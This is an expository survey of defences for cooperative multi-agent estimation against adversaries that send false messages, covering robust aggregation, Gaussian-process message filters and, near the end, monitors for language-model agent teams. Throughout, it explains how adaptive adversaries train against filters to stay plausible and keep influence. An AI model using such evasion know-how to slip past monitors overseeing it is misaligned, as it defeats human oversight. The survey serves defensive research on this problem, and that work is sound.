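# Robustness of cooperative multi-agent state estimation to an omniscient adversary that feeds false observations to neighbours

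## Shared state estimation and what an omniscient adversary can do

In cooperative multi-agent state estimation, agents with partial views of a situation share information so that each gets a better picture than it could form alone. The agents may be drones, cars, sensors on a power grid or software trained in simulation. An agent usually cannot check a report about a place it cannot see, so it relies on its neighbours to be honest. A dishonest agent can therefore feed false observations to its neighbours and shift their estimates. Research on robustness studies how large that shift can get, and usually assumes the worst case, in which the adversary knows how the honest agents work, including their defences. Such an adversary is usually called "omniscient", though it often does not know everything.

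### What the agents compute

The *state* is what the team is trying to estimate, such as the position of a target, the category of an image or a map of obstacles. An agent's *observation* is its own sensor data about the state, which is usually noisy and covers only a small part of it. The agent uses its observations to form a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the possible states or, in simpler systems, a single best estimate. Agents that look at different parts of the world hold different beliefs, and *When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) argues that this difference makes communication valuable.

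The *communication graph* records who can send to whom, and an agent's *neighbours* are the agents from which it receives messages directly. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) describes the exchange as a chain of three functions. Agent *i* first encodes its observation as a message, *m<sub>i</sub>* = enc(*o<sub>i</sub>*), and sends it. The *aggregation rule*, agg, then combines the agent's own observation with the messages it has received, *f<sub>i</sub>* = agg(*o<sub>i</sub>*, {*m<sub>j</sub>*}), and a last function turns *f<sub>i</sub>* into an estimate or an action. The aggregation rule can be a simple average or an opaque neural network layer. False messages enter the receiver's belief through this rule, so it is the natural place for a defence.

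When the agents act as well as estimate, the standard model is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) lists its parts: the agents, the possible states, the actions and observations available to each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everybody's actions, the probability of each set of observations, and a single reward shared by the team. Each agent follows a *policy*, which maps its own history of observations and actions to its next action. Finding the best set of policies is NEXP-complete, so it essentially takes doubly exponential time, whereas the same problem takes polynomial time if every agent sees the full state. If communication were fast, free and perfect, each agent could act on what all of them had seen. *Certifiably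 Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) adds communication to the model by giving each agent a second policy that produces messages, and by feeding the messages the agent receives into its first policy.

Kaman's experiments suggest how much agents' success can depend on communication. Five predators, each able to see only the cells around it, searched a ten-by-ten grid for a stationary prey. Their success rate rose from zero without communication to 88.6% with IC3Net, an earlier system in which agents learn when to transmit. CommNet, in which every agent broadcasts at every step, reached only 18% in a single training run, so sending more messages does not necessarily improve performance.

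In theory an honest message cannot hurt. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that

$$H(o \mid o^-) \ge H(o \mid o^-, m^-)$$

where *H* is entropy, the average uncertainty about a quantity, *o* stands for the next observations, and *o*⁻ and *m*⁻ for the earlier observations and messages. Knowing the messages as well leaves the agent, on average, at least as sure as before. The proof needs only the fact that mutual information is never negative. Strictly speaking, then, the inequality holds for lies too, but only for a receiver that knows how the liar lies. An ordinary receiver reads every message through the statistical link between messages and world that honest senders follow. A liar breaks that link, and the receiver can end up both wrong and confident.

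### One lie in an average

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10. Four honest agents report 8, 9, 11 and 12, and the receiver takes the mean of five reports. To make that mean 20, the fifth agent needs the five reports to add up to 100. The honest reports add up to 40, so it sends 60.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. Take any weighted sum of reports in which no weight is zero. A single dishonest contributor can make the result equal any target *U* by sending

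$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

where *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the weight on report *V<sub>i</sub>* and the liar is number *n*. Their reports were gradient vectors from machines training a model together, but the algebra does not care. Trusting the suspect less does not help much either. If the receiver puts a weight of 0.1 on the liar and 0.225 on each of the others, the liar sends 110 where it would have sent 60.

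The formula contains the honest reports, so the liar must know their sum to set the mean to exactly 20. A liar who knows only that the sum is between 36 and 44 can still send 60 and get a mean between 19.2 and 20.8. Under a plain average, seeing everyone's data makes the attack more precise, but the attack is possible without it.

Suppose the receiver takes the median, the middle value of the five. If the liar sends 60, the sorted list is 8, 9, 11, 12, 60 and the median is 11. It is still 11 if the liar sends a million. A very low report gives 9, and a report between 9 and 11 becomes the median itself. The liar can therefore shift the result, but only within the range 9 to 11. The width of this range depends on how closely the honest agents agree. Had they reported 2, 3, 17 and 18, the liar could have chosen anything from 3 to 17. Blanchard and colleagues state that with *f* liars, the median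 of more than 2*f* numbers always lies between two honest values.

*Trimming* is a related method in which the receiver discards the most extreme values and averages the rest. If it drops the highest and lowest of the five reports, the liar can move the average only within a range from about 9.33 to 10.67. *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a rule of this kind for agents that repeatedly adjust their values towards their neighbours'. Without trimming, one agent that holds its value constant can pull all the others to that value.

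Less obvious rules can fail when two liars cooperate. Suppose the receiver picks the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. If one liar sends 60, the rule picks 12, so the lie has little effect. But if one liar sends 210 and a second sends 50, the mean of all six reports is exactly 50. The mean minimises total squared distance, so the receiver picks 50. Blanchard and colleagues describe this attack and propose a rule called Krum to counter it, which scores each report only by its distance to the reports nearest to it. On the original five reports, Krum returns 9 or 11, which tie. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, an extension of Krum that practitioners often prefer because it gives better results.

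### One lie in a Bayesian update

Agents deciding between two hypotheses can exchange *likelihood ratios*. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the sender's observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the reports are independent given the state, the receiver multiplies its prior odds by each ratio it receives.

If a receiver starts with even prior odds and three honest neighbours each report evidence of 4 to 1 for the truth, the odds for the truth become 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If one liar then reports 1000 to 1 against it, the odds become 64 to 1000 and the probability falls to 6%. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) describes the same weakness in the classical sequential test, where one factor near zero or infinity can ruin the whole product. This is the same failure as with averaging, because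 multiplying ratios adds their logarithms, which is a weighted sum. A liar can therefore produce any final odds it wants. For example, it could leave the receiver exactly undecided by reporting 64 to 1 against the truth.

The remedy is to cap each ratio. With a cap of 4 to 1 in either direction, the liar's report counts as 4 to 1 against the truth, and the final odds are 64 to 4, or 16 to 1, in favour of the truth, a probability of about 94%. The statistician Peter Huber analysed this kind of capping in 1965 for a tester whose data come partly from an unknown contaminating source. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the capped test is minimax optimal, meaning that no other test has a smaller worst-case error, provided that the caps suit the two hypotheses and the amount of contamination.

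That proviso matters because a single liar at the 4-to-1 cap would outweigh all three honest neighbours if they had only weak evidence. At 1.5 to 1 each, for example, their product would be about 3.4 to 1. A tight cap also means that an honest neighbour with overwhelming evidence counts for no more than a mildly informed one. Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that, for some pairs of hypotheses, a test that assumes very slightly too little contamination breaks down completely, with its two error rates adding up to nearly 1 as the data grow.

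They also compare an adversary that fixes its contamination in advance with an omniscient one that sees the full dataset first, and find the omniscient one essentially no stronger. Up to constant factors, the tester needs as many samples against it as against the first adversary with a marginally larger share of the data. This result concerns one tester with one pool of independent samples, and it may not carry over to networks of agents.

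The protection a cap provides also depends on where it is applied. In *Robust Sequential Detection in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2018), networked agents cap the logarithm of each new likelihood ratio, add it to a running total, and take weighted averages of their neighbours' totals. This protects the network against outlying measurements, but the totals themselves are not capped, so the cap would not limit a total that a neighbour had falsified.

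### Describing the adversary

A threat model specifies what an adversary can do through several independent assumptions, one of which is how many agents it controls. No majority-based defence survives a dishonest majority, so designers assume a limit. Some allow at most *f* adversaries in the whole network. The more permissive *f-local* assumption allows at most *f* among the neighbours of any one honest agent. *Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) points out that every attack within the first limit is also within the second, but not the reverse. A large network can contain far more than *f* adversaries and still meet the f-local limit if they are spread out. LeBlanc and colleagues instead limit the fraction of each agent's neighbours that can be adversaries, which suits networks where some agents have many more links than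 others.

Adversary models also differ in whether an agent can send different messages to different neighbours. A *Byzantine* agent can, and it may also send anything and collude with other adversaries. In the averaging example, it could send 60 to one neighbour and −40 to another that holds the same four honest reports. The first would settle on 20 and the second on 0. Control theorists use "malicious" for an agent that may send any false value but must send the same one to every neighbour. *Reaching Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Networks via Multi-Hop Relays* (2024) matches each model to a type of network: malicious agents fit broadcast networks, where every neighbour hears the same transmission, and Byzantine agents fit point-to-point networks. In Blanchard and colleagues' setting, all reports go to one server, so "Byzantine" there just means that an agent's reports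 can be arbitrary.

The risk of detection also limits the adversary. The report of 60 raises the average but is clearly out of place beside 8, 9, 11 and 12. An adversary that must stay at or below 13 to avoid suspicion can raise the mean only to 10.6. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) model this constraint with an alarm that goes off when measurements stray too far from the system model's predictions, and look for attacks that do harm while staying under the threshold. Even the Byzantine agents of LeBlanc and colleagues must change their values continuously over time, because a sudden jump would give them away.

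An adversary may aim to sabotage the team, or it may pursue its own goal and harm the team only as a side effect. Mitchell and colleagues test both cases. In one experiment the adversary tries to make the other agents misclassify an image, and in another it tries to cover as much ground as it can. They assume that the honest agents don't know the adversary's aim. That seems right for a defence, since a self-interested adversary may send false messages that make no sense as sabotage.

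### Four levels of knowledge and two meanings of "omniscient"

Mitchell and colleagues sort dishonest agents by what they know. A *faulty* agent sends bad messages with no goal. A *naive* agent knows how the honest agents encode messages and choose actions, and how their aggregation rule treats normal messages, so it can manipulate them, but it does not know that they might be checking. A *cautious* agent knows that some check may exist but not how it works, and keeps its messages within the range of normal ones. An *omniscient* agent knows the communication and detection methods perfectly and optimises directly against them.

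Omniscience here means knowing exactly how a particular defence will judge a false message. Without a filter, the omniscient adversary is therefore the same as the naive one. Even an omniscient adversary does not see the other agents' observations. In the image experiment, it creates its false message by passing the one it would have sent if honest through a small neural network.

Control theory adopted the term "omniscient" separately. In *Secure Distributed State Estimation of an LTI system over Time-varying Networks*, Mitra and Sundaram (2018) assume that the omniscient adversary knows the network, the dynamics (the equations by which the state changes) and the algorithm that the honest sensors run. This does not automatically include every sensor's readings. However, their system has no noise, so an adversary that also learned the state at one moment and knew what each sensor measures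 could compute all later readings, which it could not do if the sensors were noisy.

Some authors assume the adversary knows more. *Resilient consensus for multi-agent systems subject to differential privacy requirements* (2018) adds the other agents' initial conditions to the list of what it knows. LeBlanc and colleagues give the adversary all the other agents' current values, the full network, the update rules, and the identities and plans of its fellow adversaries. They give the same knowledge to an agent that can misbehave only by ceasing to change its value, so it can do little except choose the most damaging moment to stop. Blanchard and colleagues also let the adversary see the other workers' vectors, which it needs to calculate the vector that makes a weighted average exactly equal its chosen target.

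Because "omniscient" is used in so many ways, it is useful to follow Teixeira and colleagues in treating prior knowledge of the system, access to its live data, and the power to alter signals as three separate resources. An eavesdropper has only access to live data. A replay attack records sensor data and plays it back later, so it requires the ability to read and overwrite the data but no knowledge of the system. Other attacks use a rough model of the system and no live data. An adversary can therefore have complete knowledge of the system's rules without access to its observations, or the reverse.

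*Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) describes relatively weak adversaries, misbehaving agents that do not know the network's layout, the values of agents beyond their own neighbours or which other agents are misbehaving. Adversaries with limited knowledge can still do harm. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests attackers that have no paired records of what the agents saw and did. Earlier attacks of this kind, apart from random noise, had assumed access to at least those records. In several of the paper's 22 tasks, an attack with less information matched or beat attacks that first learn to imitate the team.

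### False messages and other ways to go wrong

A false message differs from interference with an agent's own sensors. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies sensor interference as observation uncertainty, along with sensor inaccuracy, and separates it from uncertainty about actions and about the environment. Sensor interference can still lead to false messages. If someone tampers with an honest agent's camera, the agent will pass on what it wrongly saw, and its neighbours face the same problem as if it had lied. A good aggregation rule may protect the neighbours, but it does less for the agent itself if that agent trusts its own readings more than those it receives.

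An adversary can also do harm through actions, for instance by steering one agent so that another reacts badly. Sun and colleagues observe that this tends to reveal the attacker, because the agent that behaves oddly also earns less reward. Altered messages leave the sender's visible behaviour unchanged, and the victim may never work out which message was false. In their example, a vehicle navigates by the average of GPS coordinates from others, and an attacker can learn to send extreme coordinates. They consider random faults, such as a broken sensor or a garbled transmission, no worse than attacks. A fault might by accident produce the most damaging message possible, but an attacker free to send arbitrary messages could send the same one.

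### Why designers assume the worst

The same reasoning explains the interest in omniscient adversaries. An omniscient adversary can do anything a less informed one can, so a guarantee that holds against all of its strategies also covers naive or cautious adversaries and faulty agents. Mitra and Sundaram give this as their reason for the assumption. Sun and colleagues want a defence that works whichever attack comes, since its designer cannot know this in advance. They look for a *certificate*, a proof that the output stays correct, or within stated bounds, whatever a limited number of adversaries send. The median of five reports has a simple certificate of this kind, since it lies between two honest values even if one agent lies.

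The guarantee also covers adversaries that know less, but not a larger number of adversaries. A rule that withstands one liar per neighbourhood is not guaranteed to withstand two, and designers have to judge how many to plan for because the mathematics doesn't determine that number. The guarantee also requires *redundancy*, meaning enough independent sources for the same part of the state that honest reports can outweigh false ones. Mitra and Sundaram show that when only two sensors measure something and one of them may be lying, no algorithm can always identify which one the rest of the network should believe.

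Testing a filter against one omniscient adversary is weaker than proving a result about all of them. The omniscient adversary of Mitchell and colleagues is a neural network trained against their filter. It did far better against that filter than the naive and cautious adversaries, but it is only the best adversary that their training found. At first they had to penalise it for straying from its honest message, because otherwise it could fail to find any false messages to which the filter gave noticeable weight.

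## Six agents classify an image from small patches

Mitchell and colleagues first tried their omniscient adversary in 2020, on a small image-recognition task with tiny networks. This early result is still useful because they measured the adversary's attack both with and without the filter. Readers can therefore tell how much of the protection comes from suppressing lies and how much from pushing the adversary towards milder ones.

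Six agents classify a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as an airplane or an automobile. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled images. Mitchell and colleagues used only these two of its ten categories, which left 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Each agent sees a patch of 9 by 9 pixels at a random position, about 8% of the picture, so the team sees less than half of it even when no patches overlap. The set-up stands in for drones that photograph the ground below them and pool what they see.

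Each agent sends one message to the other five and then makes its own decision. A receiver knows where the senders are relative to itself, but not where any agent is within the image. The honest agents have no examples of the adversary's behaviour to learn from, and they can identify the lying agent only from the messages.

### What an agent sends

The messages come from a *variational auto-encoder*, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data without labels. The encoder turns a patch into a short list of numbers, its *latent vector*, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the patch from that list. For each entry, the encoder gives the mean and standard deviation of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution instead of an exact number. The agent sends these means and standard deviations to its neighbours, so each message is a belief about the patch's compressed content that includes how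 uncertain the belief is.

An ordinary variational auto-encoder treats every input as unrelated to the rest. That would be wrong here, because all six patches come from one picture. If one patch is blue sky, the patch beside it probably is too. Mitchell and colleagues capture this with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. In this case the function assigns a latent vector to every position in the picture, and the agents see its effects at six positions. The Gaussian process makes the six latent vectors jointly Gaussian:

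$$P(Z \mid X) = \mathcal{N}(0, K(X))$$

Here *Z* stands for the latent vectors and *X* for the agents' positions. *K*(*X*) is a table of covariances, showing how strongly each entry of one agent's vector should vary with each entry of another's. A separate neural network computes this table from the agents' relative positions. The network is trained on ordinary images, so the filter requires no examples of false observations.

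This network guarantees a valid covariance table only for two agents at a time. For three or more, it can produce covariances that no real set of quantities could have. Mitchell and colleagues relied on training to fix this, and report that after some early failures the tables became valid for almost all inputs.

### Three explanations for a message

The filter compares three explanations for each message:

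- *Truth*: the sender's latent vector belongs to the same picture as everyone else's, and correlates with theirs as the Gaussian process predicts.
- *Plausible lie*: the message describes a patch that could exist, but in an unrelated picture, so it correlates with nobody's.
- *Implausible lie*: the message can be anything, including a description of a patch that never occurs in real pictures. Every latent vector is equally likely.

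The filter evaluates whole assignments, each of which gives every agent one of the three explanations. It cannot evaluate messages one at a time, because a patch of tarmac may look odd only when every patch around it is sky. Six agents and three explanations make 729 assignments. If the filter allows for at most one liar, only 13 remain: one in which every agent is honest, and 12 in which one of the six tells one of the two kinds of lie.

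For each assignment *h*, the filter then estimates how probable the agents' observations *O* would be:

$$\log P(O \mid X, h) \approx -D_{KL}\big(Q(Z \mid O)\,\|\,P(Z \mid X, h)\big) + C$$

*Q*(*Z* | *O*) is the distribution the messages describe, *P*(*Z* | *X*, *h*) is the distribution the assignment predicts, and *C* is the same for every assignment. *D<sub>KL</sub>*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *Q* is from *P*. The formula omits a term that Mitchell and colleagues assume is about equal for all assignments. They concede that this assumption is harder to justify for implausible lies, but found that the filter still detects extreme messages.

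Bayes' rule combines these scores with a prior probability for each assignment. The *confidence weight* of a neighbour is the total probability of all assignments in which it is honest.

### The Bayes step in small numbers

Suppose there are only three agents, and each message is one exact number. Honest numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, and the Gaussian process predicts a correlation of 0.8 between any two agents' honest numbers. Agent A gets 1 from its own patch and takes it as true. Agent B reports 1 and agent C reports −1. A assumes at most one neighbour is lying. It assigns each neighbour a prior probability of 0.9 of telling the truth and 0.05 of telling each kind of lie.

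If everyone is honest, C's number should be close to the other two, so the three numbers together have a probability density of only 0.00024. If C is telling a plausible lie, its number is unrelated to the others, so the density is 0.152 for A and B agreeing on 1, times 0.242 for C's −1, or 0.037. For an implausible lie, we assume every number has a density of 0.01.

| Assignment | Prior | Density of the numbers | Prior × density | Probability after Bayes' rule |
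|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C both honest | 0.81 | 0.00024 | 0.00019 | 9.8% |
| C tells a plausible lie | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.00166 | 85.6% |
| C tells an implausible lie | 0.045 | 0.0015 | 0.00007 | 3.5% |
| B tells a plausible lie | 0.045 | 0.00043 | 0.00002 | 1.0% |
| B tells an implausible lie | 0.045 | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.04% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of all five. C is honest in the first assignment and the last two, so its confidence weight is about 0.11. B's weight is much higher, at 0.99, because A's own observation agrees with B's.

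In the real system, the weights enter a layer of a graph neural network, a kind of network that combines information from connected agents:

$$f_i = \sigma\Big(h_0(z_i) + \sum_{j} \frac{c_i(j)}{\sqrt{|N_i||N_j|}}\, h_1(z_j)\Big)$$

*c<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) is the confidence weight that agent *i* gives agent *j*, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is a latent vector sampled from the distribution in *j*'s message. The functions *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> are learned linear maps, *σ* is a nonlinear function, and the square root adjusts for how many neighbours the agents have. The layer works as it would without the filter when every weight is 1, and a weight of 0 removes a neighbour's message.

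In the toy version, suppose A adds up the messages, each multiplied by its weight, and C wants to make that sum as low as possible. Its best choice of number is not the most extreme one:

| C's message | Confidence weight of C | C's contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.58 | −0.29 |
| −1 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| −2 | 0.0002 | −0.0004 |

Without the filter, −2 would do the most harm of these five values, and −20 would do even more. With the filter, the most harmful false value is around −0.5. An adversary that knows how the weights work can find this value, but one that doesn't will probably send a value that is too extreme and have almost no effect.

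### Training the adversary against the filter

Mitchell and colleagues first train the honest team without a filter. They train the auto-encoder and the Gaussian process, then the layer that combines messages and the network that makes the final decision. Finally, they add the filter and adjust its priors until honest agents receive an average weight of 0.9.

The naive adversary trains against a team with no filter. The omniscient adversary trains against a team that uses the filter, so it learns to balance how misleading a message is against how much weight the message keeps. At first, a penalty keeps its messages close to the honest one. A second training stage removes the penalty so that the adversary can do as much harm as possible.

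The cautious adversary is meant to stay within the range of normal messages. Mitchell and colleagues trained it against a simpler filter, which checks whether each message is plausible by itself and ignores the correlations between agents. The cautious adversary is thus omniscient with respect to this simpler filter. The researchers also tested a third filter, which rejects any message whose numbers are too large overall.

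### Accuracy

The table gives the honest agents' accuracy in each case. Guessing would score about 0.5. A dash means that Mitchell and colleagues give no separate figure for that combination.

| Filter | No adversary | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.549 | – |
| Limit on message size | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.563 | – |
| Each message judged alone | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.733 | – | 0.540 |
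| Gaussian process | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.635 |

One naive adversary among the six agents reduces the accuracy of a team without a filter to chance. All three filters stop the attack, so it must be crude enough for even a size limit to block.

The cautious adversary is a better test of the Gaussian process. Each of its messages looks normal on its own, and the size limit does not reduce their weight. Only the filter that compares messages with each other keeps accuracy high, at 0.735.

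The filter doesn't seem to hurt the team's performance when there is no adversary. Accuracy rises from 0.750 to 0.762 in that case, but this is probably noise, because a difference of about one percentage point can easily arise by chance with 2,000 test images, and the team's loss got slightly worse.

### Most of the protection comes from milder attacks

Unlike accuracy, the *loss* takes into account how sure the agents were of their answers. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that an agent gave to the correct category. An agent that always answers 50–50 has a loss of 0.693. The honest team without a filter has a loss of 0.508. The naive adversary adds 2.934 to this, an increase of 578%, which brings the total to about five times the loss of the 50–50 agent, because the honest agents are often very confident in wrong answers.

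The omniscient adversary's attack adds only 0.148 to the loss when the filter is on. When Mitchell and colleagues switched the filter off and left the attack unchanged, the same attack added 0.174, so the filter removes just about 15% of this attack's harm.

The filter still makes a large difference because it forces the adversary to give up the naive attack. It would remove 99.7% of that attack's harm. The harm from the worst attack in the experiment therefore falls from 2.934 to 0.148. The switch to a milder attack accounts for 2.76 of this reduction and the lower weights for 0.03. A designer who looked only at the omniscient adversary's weights would conclude that the filter was failing, although it had removed most of the possible damage.

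The improvement looks smaller when measured by accuracy. The naive adversary lowers an unfiltered team's accuracy by 24.8 percentage points, and the omniscient one lowers a filtered team's by 12.7, about half as much. The filter is much better at preventing confident errors than at preventing errors overall. Which measure matters more depends on whether the agents act on their confidence or only on their answer.

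The damage could exceed 0.148, since different training might have found a worse attack. An adversary that also saw the other agents' patches could work out its own weight for any message before sending it. The attack is also partly specific to the Gaussian-process filter. It added only 0.106 against the simpler filter that evaluates each message alone, even though that filter is weaker overall. An omniscient adversary trained against the simpler filter added 0.312, about twice the 0.148 added against the Gaussian-process filter.

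The filter detected the faulty agent perfectly but removed only a third of the 0.024 that the agent added to the loss. Some of the remaining increase is presumably due to the team having five useful patches instead of six.

### More liars than the filter allows for

In a variant with eight agents, Mitchell and colleagues used one, two or three cautious adversaries and varied how many the filter allowed for. When the filter allowed for one, accuracy was 0.768 with one adversary, 0.578 with two and 0.522 with three. Accuracy fell because this filter only considers assignments with at most one adversary, so when there are two, it must treat at least one of them as honest.

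Allowing for too many liars does much less harm. A filter that allowed for three scored 0.751 when there was only one, 0.737 when there were two and 0.707 when there were three. It also takes more computation, since it must compare 577 assignments instead of 17. Erring on the high side therefore seems better, at least while most agents are honest, but these scores come only from tests against the cautious adversary. Mitchell and colleagues expect that allowing for more liars would not improve the weaker results against an omniscient one.

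### Why a harmless filter cannot catch every lie

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this weakness is unavoidable. A filter that does honest teams no harm has to let honest messages through. A capable adversary can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it likes, so some of its messages will get through too. They conclude that a filter should be judged by the damage from the strongest attack that can pass it.

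The first part of the argument can be made exact. Let *δ* be the total variation distance between what the receivers see when the agent is honest and what they see when it lies. This is the largest difference in probability that the two cases give to any event. Since a confidence weight *c* always lies between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{lying}}[c] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{honest}}[c] - \delta$$

where 𝔼 is the average. Mitchell and colleagues set the honest average to 0.9, so an adversary with *δ* = 0.1 keeps an average weight of at least 0.8. No improvement to the filter can change this unless it lowers the weight of honest agents or gives the receivers more to look at.

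The harm such an adversary can do depends on how much the agents' observations overlap. If two honest agents see almost the same patch as the liar, any useful lie will conflict with their messages. But if only the liar can see the tail of an airplane, and nothing in the other patches bears on it, the liar can describe a different object that fits those patches equally well. The messages could then have come from an honest team, and *δ* is zero, but the lie can still decide the answer. The team again needs redundancy, but here nobody can count in advance how many agents cover the same fact.

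Mitchell and colleagues propose two more ways for receivers to check messages. The first compares each message with the sender's earlier ones, so a lie has to stay consistent over time. The second compares an agent's messages with its actions. Honest agents all follow the same known policy, so an agent that reports an obstacle ahead and then drives straight on has contradicted itself. They expect either check to leave an omniscient adversary with far fewer options. Neither can be used in the image task, which has only one time step and no actions.

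### Later filters for learned agents

The filter removed over 97% of the harm from the naive and cautious attacks but only 15% from an attack that had trained against it, so judging a filter requires knowing which kind of attack it was tested on. Most later filters have been tested only on attacks that had not trained against them.

One exception is *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021), which describes a filter that tries to repair suspicious messages. One network estimates how likely each message is to be malicious, and a second reconstructs the flagged messages. In one test, three predators that communicate through CommNet must cooperate to catch prey on a grid. An adversary that learned by trial and error cut the team's total reward by 40%, or by 33% in a version with penalties for failed catches. The filter brought the reward back close to normal. When Xue and colleagues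 then froze the filter and let the adversary continue to learn, the reward fell again, by about 30% and 20% respectively.

The proposed defence trains filters and adversaries in turn. At each step, each side learns the best response to the other side's current mixture of strategies and adds it to its own collection. This produces a mixture of filters, so an adversary can no longer tune its messages to a single one. The defence did slightly better than ordinary training in every task. In the predator game, the expected return was about 2% higher in one version and 11% higher in the other.

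Xue and colleagues also criticised the Gaussian-process filter, saying that it defends against random attacks but that its performance against deliberate ones was unclear. This is hard to reconcile with the naive, cautious and omniscient adversaries above, which were all trained to do harm. They argue more convincingly that the filter applies to few systems, because it requires messages that encode observations and a layer that can scale them.

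In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), each agent judges messages against its own experience. If a message places the target somewhere the agent has already searched, the agent can tell that the message is false. A network gives each message a reliability score between 0 and 1, which scales the message's influence on the agent's choice of action. Unlike the Gaussian-process filter, this network learns from examples of attacks, both random messages and messages designed to steer agents away from their best action.

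Across three tasks, the method did better overall than three alternatives under attacks it had not seen in training. The strongest attack used the agents' own networks to find harmful messages. Yu and colleagues do not report an adversary trained to keep its reliability score high. They acknowledge that the method weakens when messages are likely to carry information that no other agent has, as with the airplane's tail.

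### Checks over time and of behaviour

*Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) tests the first of the two proposals, consistency over time, on three simulated drones flying in a V. The filter records normal flights, flags reports that change in unusual ways, and replaces each flagged report with an average of that drone's recent reports. Features that track change over time were almost sufficient by themselves, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false alarms) of 0.997 out of 1. Features that compare drones with each other scored 0.623 by themselves.

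Yet this near-perfect detection reduced formation error by only 6.8% on average. The reduction was 9.5% for random noise and 3.8% for frozen messages, which repeat a drone's last report. A receiver that detects a bad message still lacks the true position. Rudzītis and Chiumento tested noise, constant offsets and frozen messages, and left adversaries that imitate normal behaviour to future work. Such an adversary could try to drift slowly enough for each change to look normal.

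*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) describes a detector that identifies compromised traffic lights in simulation, mainly from their behaviour. Each light is an agent that shares information with nearby lights. The detector summarises how each light moves between situations and actions, adds statistics about its communication, and looks for lights that differ from the rest. Its score is the probability that it ranks a compromised light as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance. With 10 of 100 lights compromised, it scored 0.982 when those lights were stuck on one phase or coordinated on the same one.

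The detector did much worse when the attack inverted the queue lengths that a light reports. On the large grid, it averaged 0.571 against that attack, while a simple check for unusual observations averaged 0.628. Of the four attacks, this one is the closest to a false observation. The detector works best on agents that act strangely, so an agent that sends false reports but acts normally would probably be harder to find. None of the four attacks adapts to the detector. Cutting off the suspected agents did not reliably improve traffic, and it made traffic significantly worse in one condition with random noise, so Murimi bases no main claim on this intervention.

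### Filters for language-model agents

Several filters from 2025 and 2026 apply the same idea to teams of language models, whose messages are text. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the Gaussian-process filter. Before a message reaches its recipient, a small network simulates how the message's effects would spread through the team. A decoder trained only on normal conversations then reconstructs the resulting states. If the reconstruction is poor, the filter blocks the message or returns it to the sender for rewriting.

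In a trial without the filter, an attack on one of six agents moved no individual agent's state by more than 3%, but it moved the combined state by 52%. Messages that look almost normal individually can therefore have a large combined effect, which is why Shi and colleagues look at the whole team. Across four kinds of attack, the filter cut the average attack success rate from 34.6% to 5.4%. They took these attacks from existing test sets and earlier work, so the result is little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker that knows the filter.

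Two other projects did test adaptive attackers. *BlindGuard* (2025) flags agents whose messages look abnormal. Its detection rate stayed high when a rewritten prompt told compromised agents to imitate the reasoning behind a correct answer, but this is a weaker test than optimising messages against the detector.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) scores each agent by its contribution to the team's answer. Its adaptive attackers know the communication graph and try to avoid detection, for instance by mixing correct answers with wrong ones. The monitor still identified malicious agents in 81–82% of cases. The team's accuracy fell only slightly, and by less than the detection rate did. According to the paper, isolating vulnerable agents can protect the answer even when the monitor misses the actual attacker. As in the image experiment,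 the detection rate alone would have been a poor measure of the damage.

For some messages, it may not be practical to judge plausibility from the content. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), three robots build a shared map by exchanging whole neural networks, each trained on what one robot has seen. The attacker sends a network trained on an altered environment, with objects added and removed. Nobody can read the objects from the network's parameters, so the false network is hard to tell from an honest update. Without a defence, the attacked robot's network ended up almost identical to the attacker's, at a distance of 0.028, compared with 0.912 when there was no attack. The defence uses trust in the sender to exclude the malicious messages, which keeps the false objects out of the map.

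## Robots cover a grid while one of them lies

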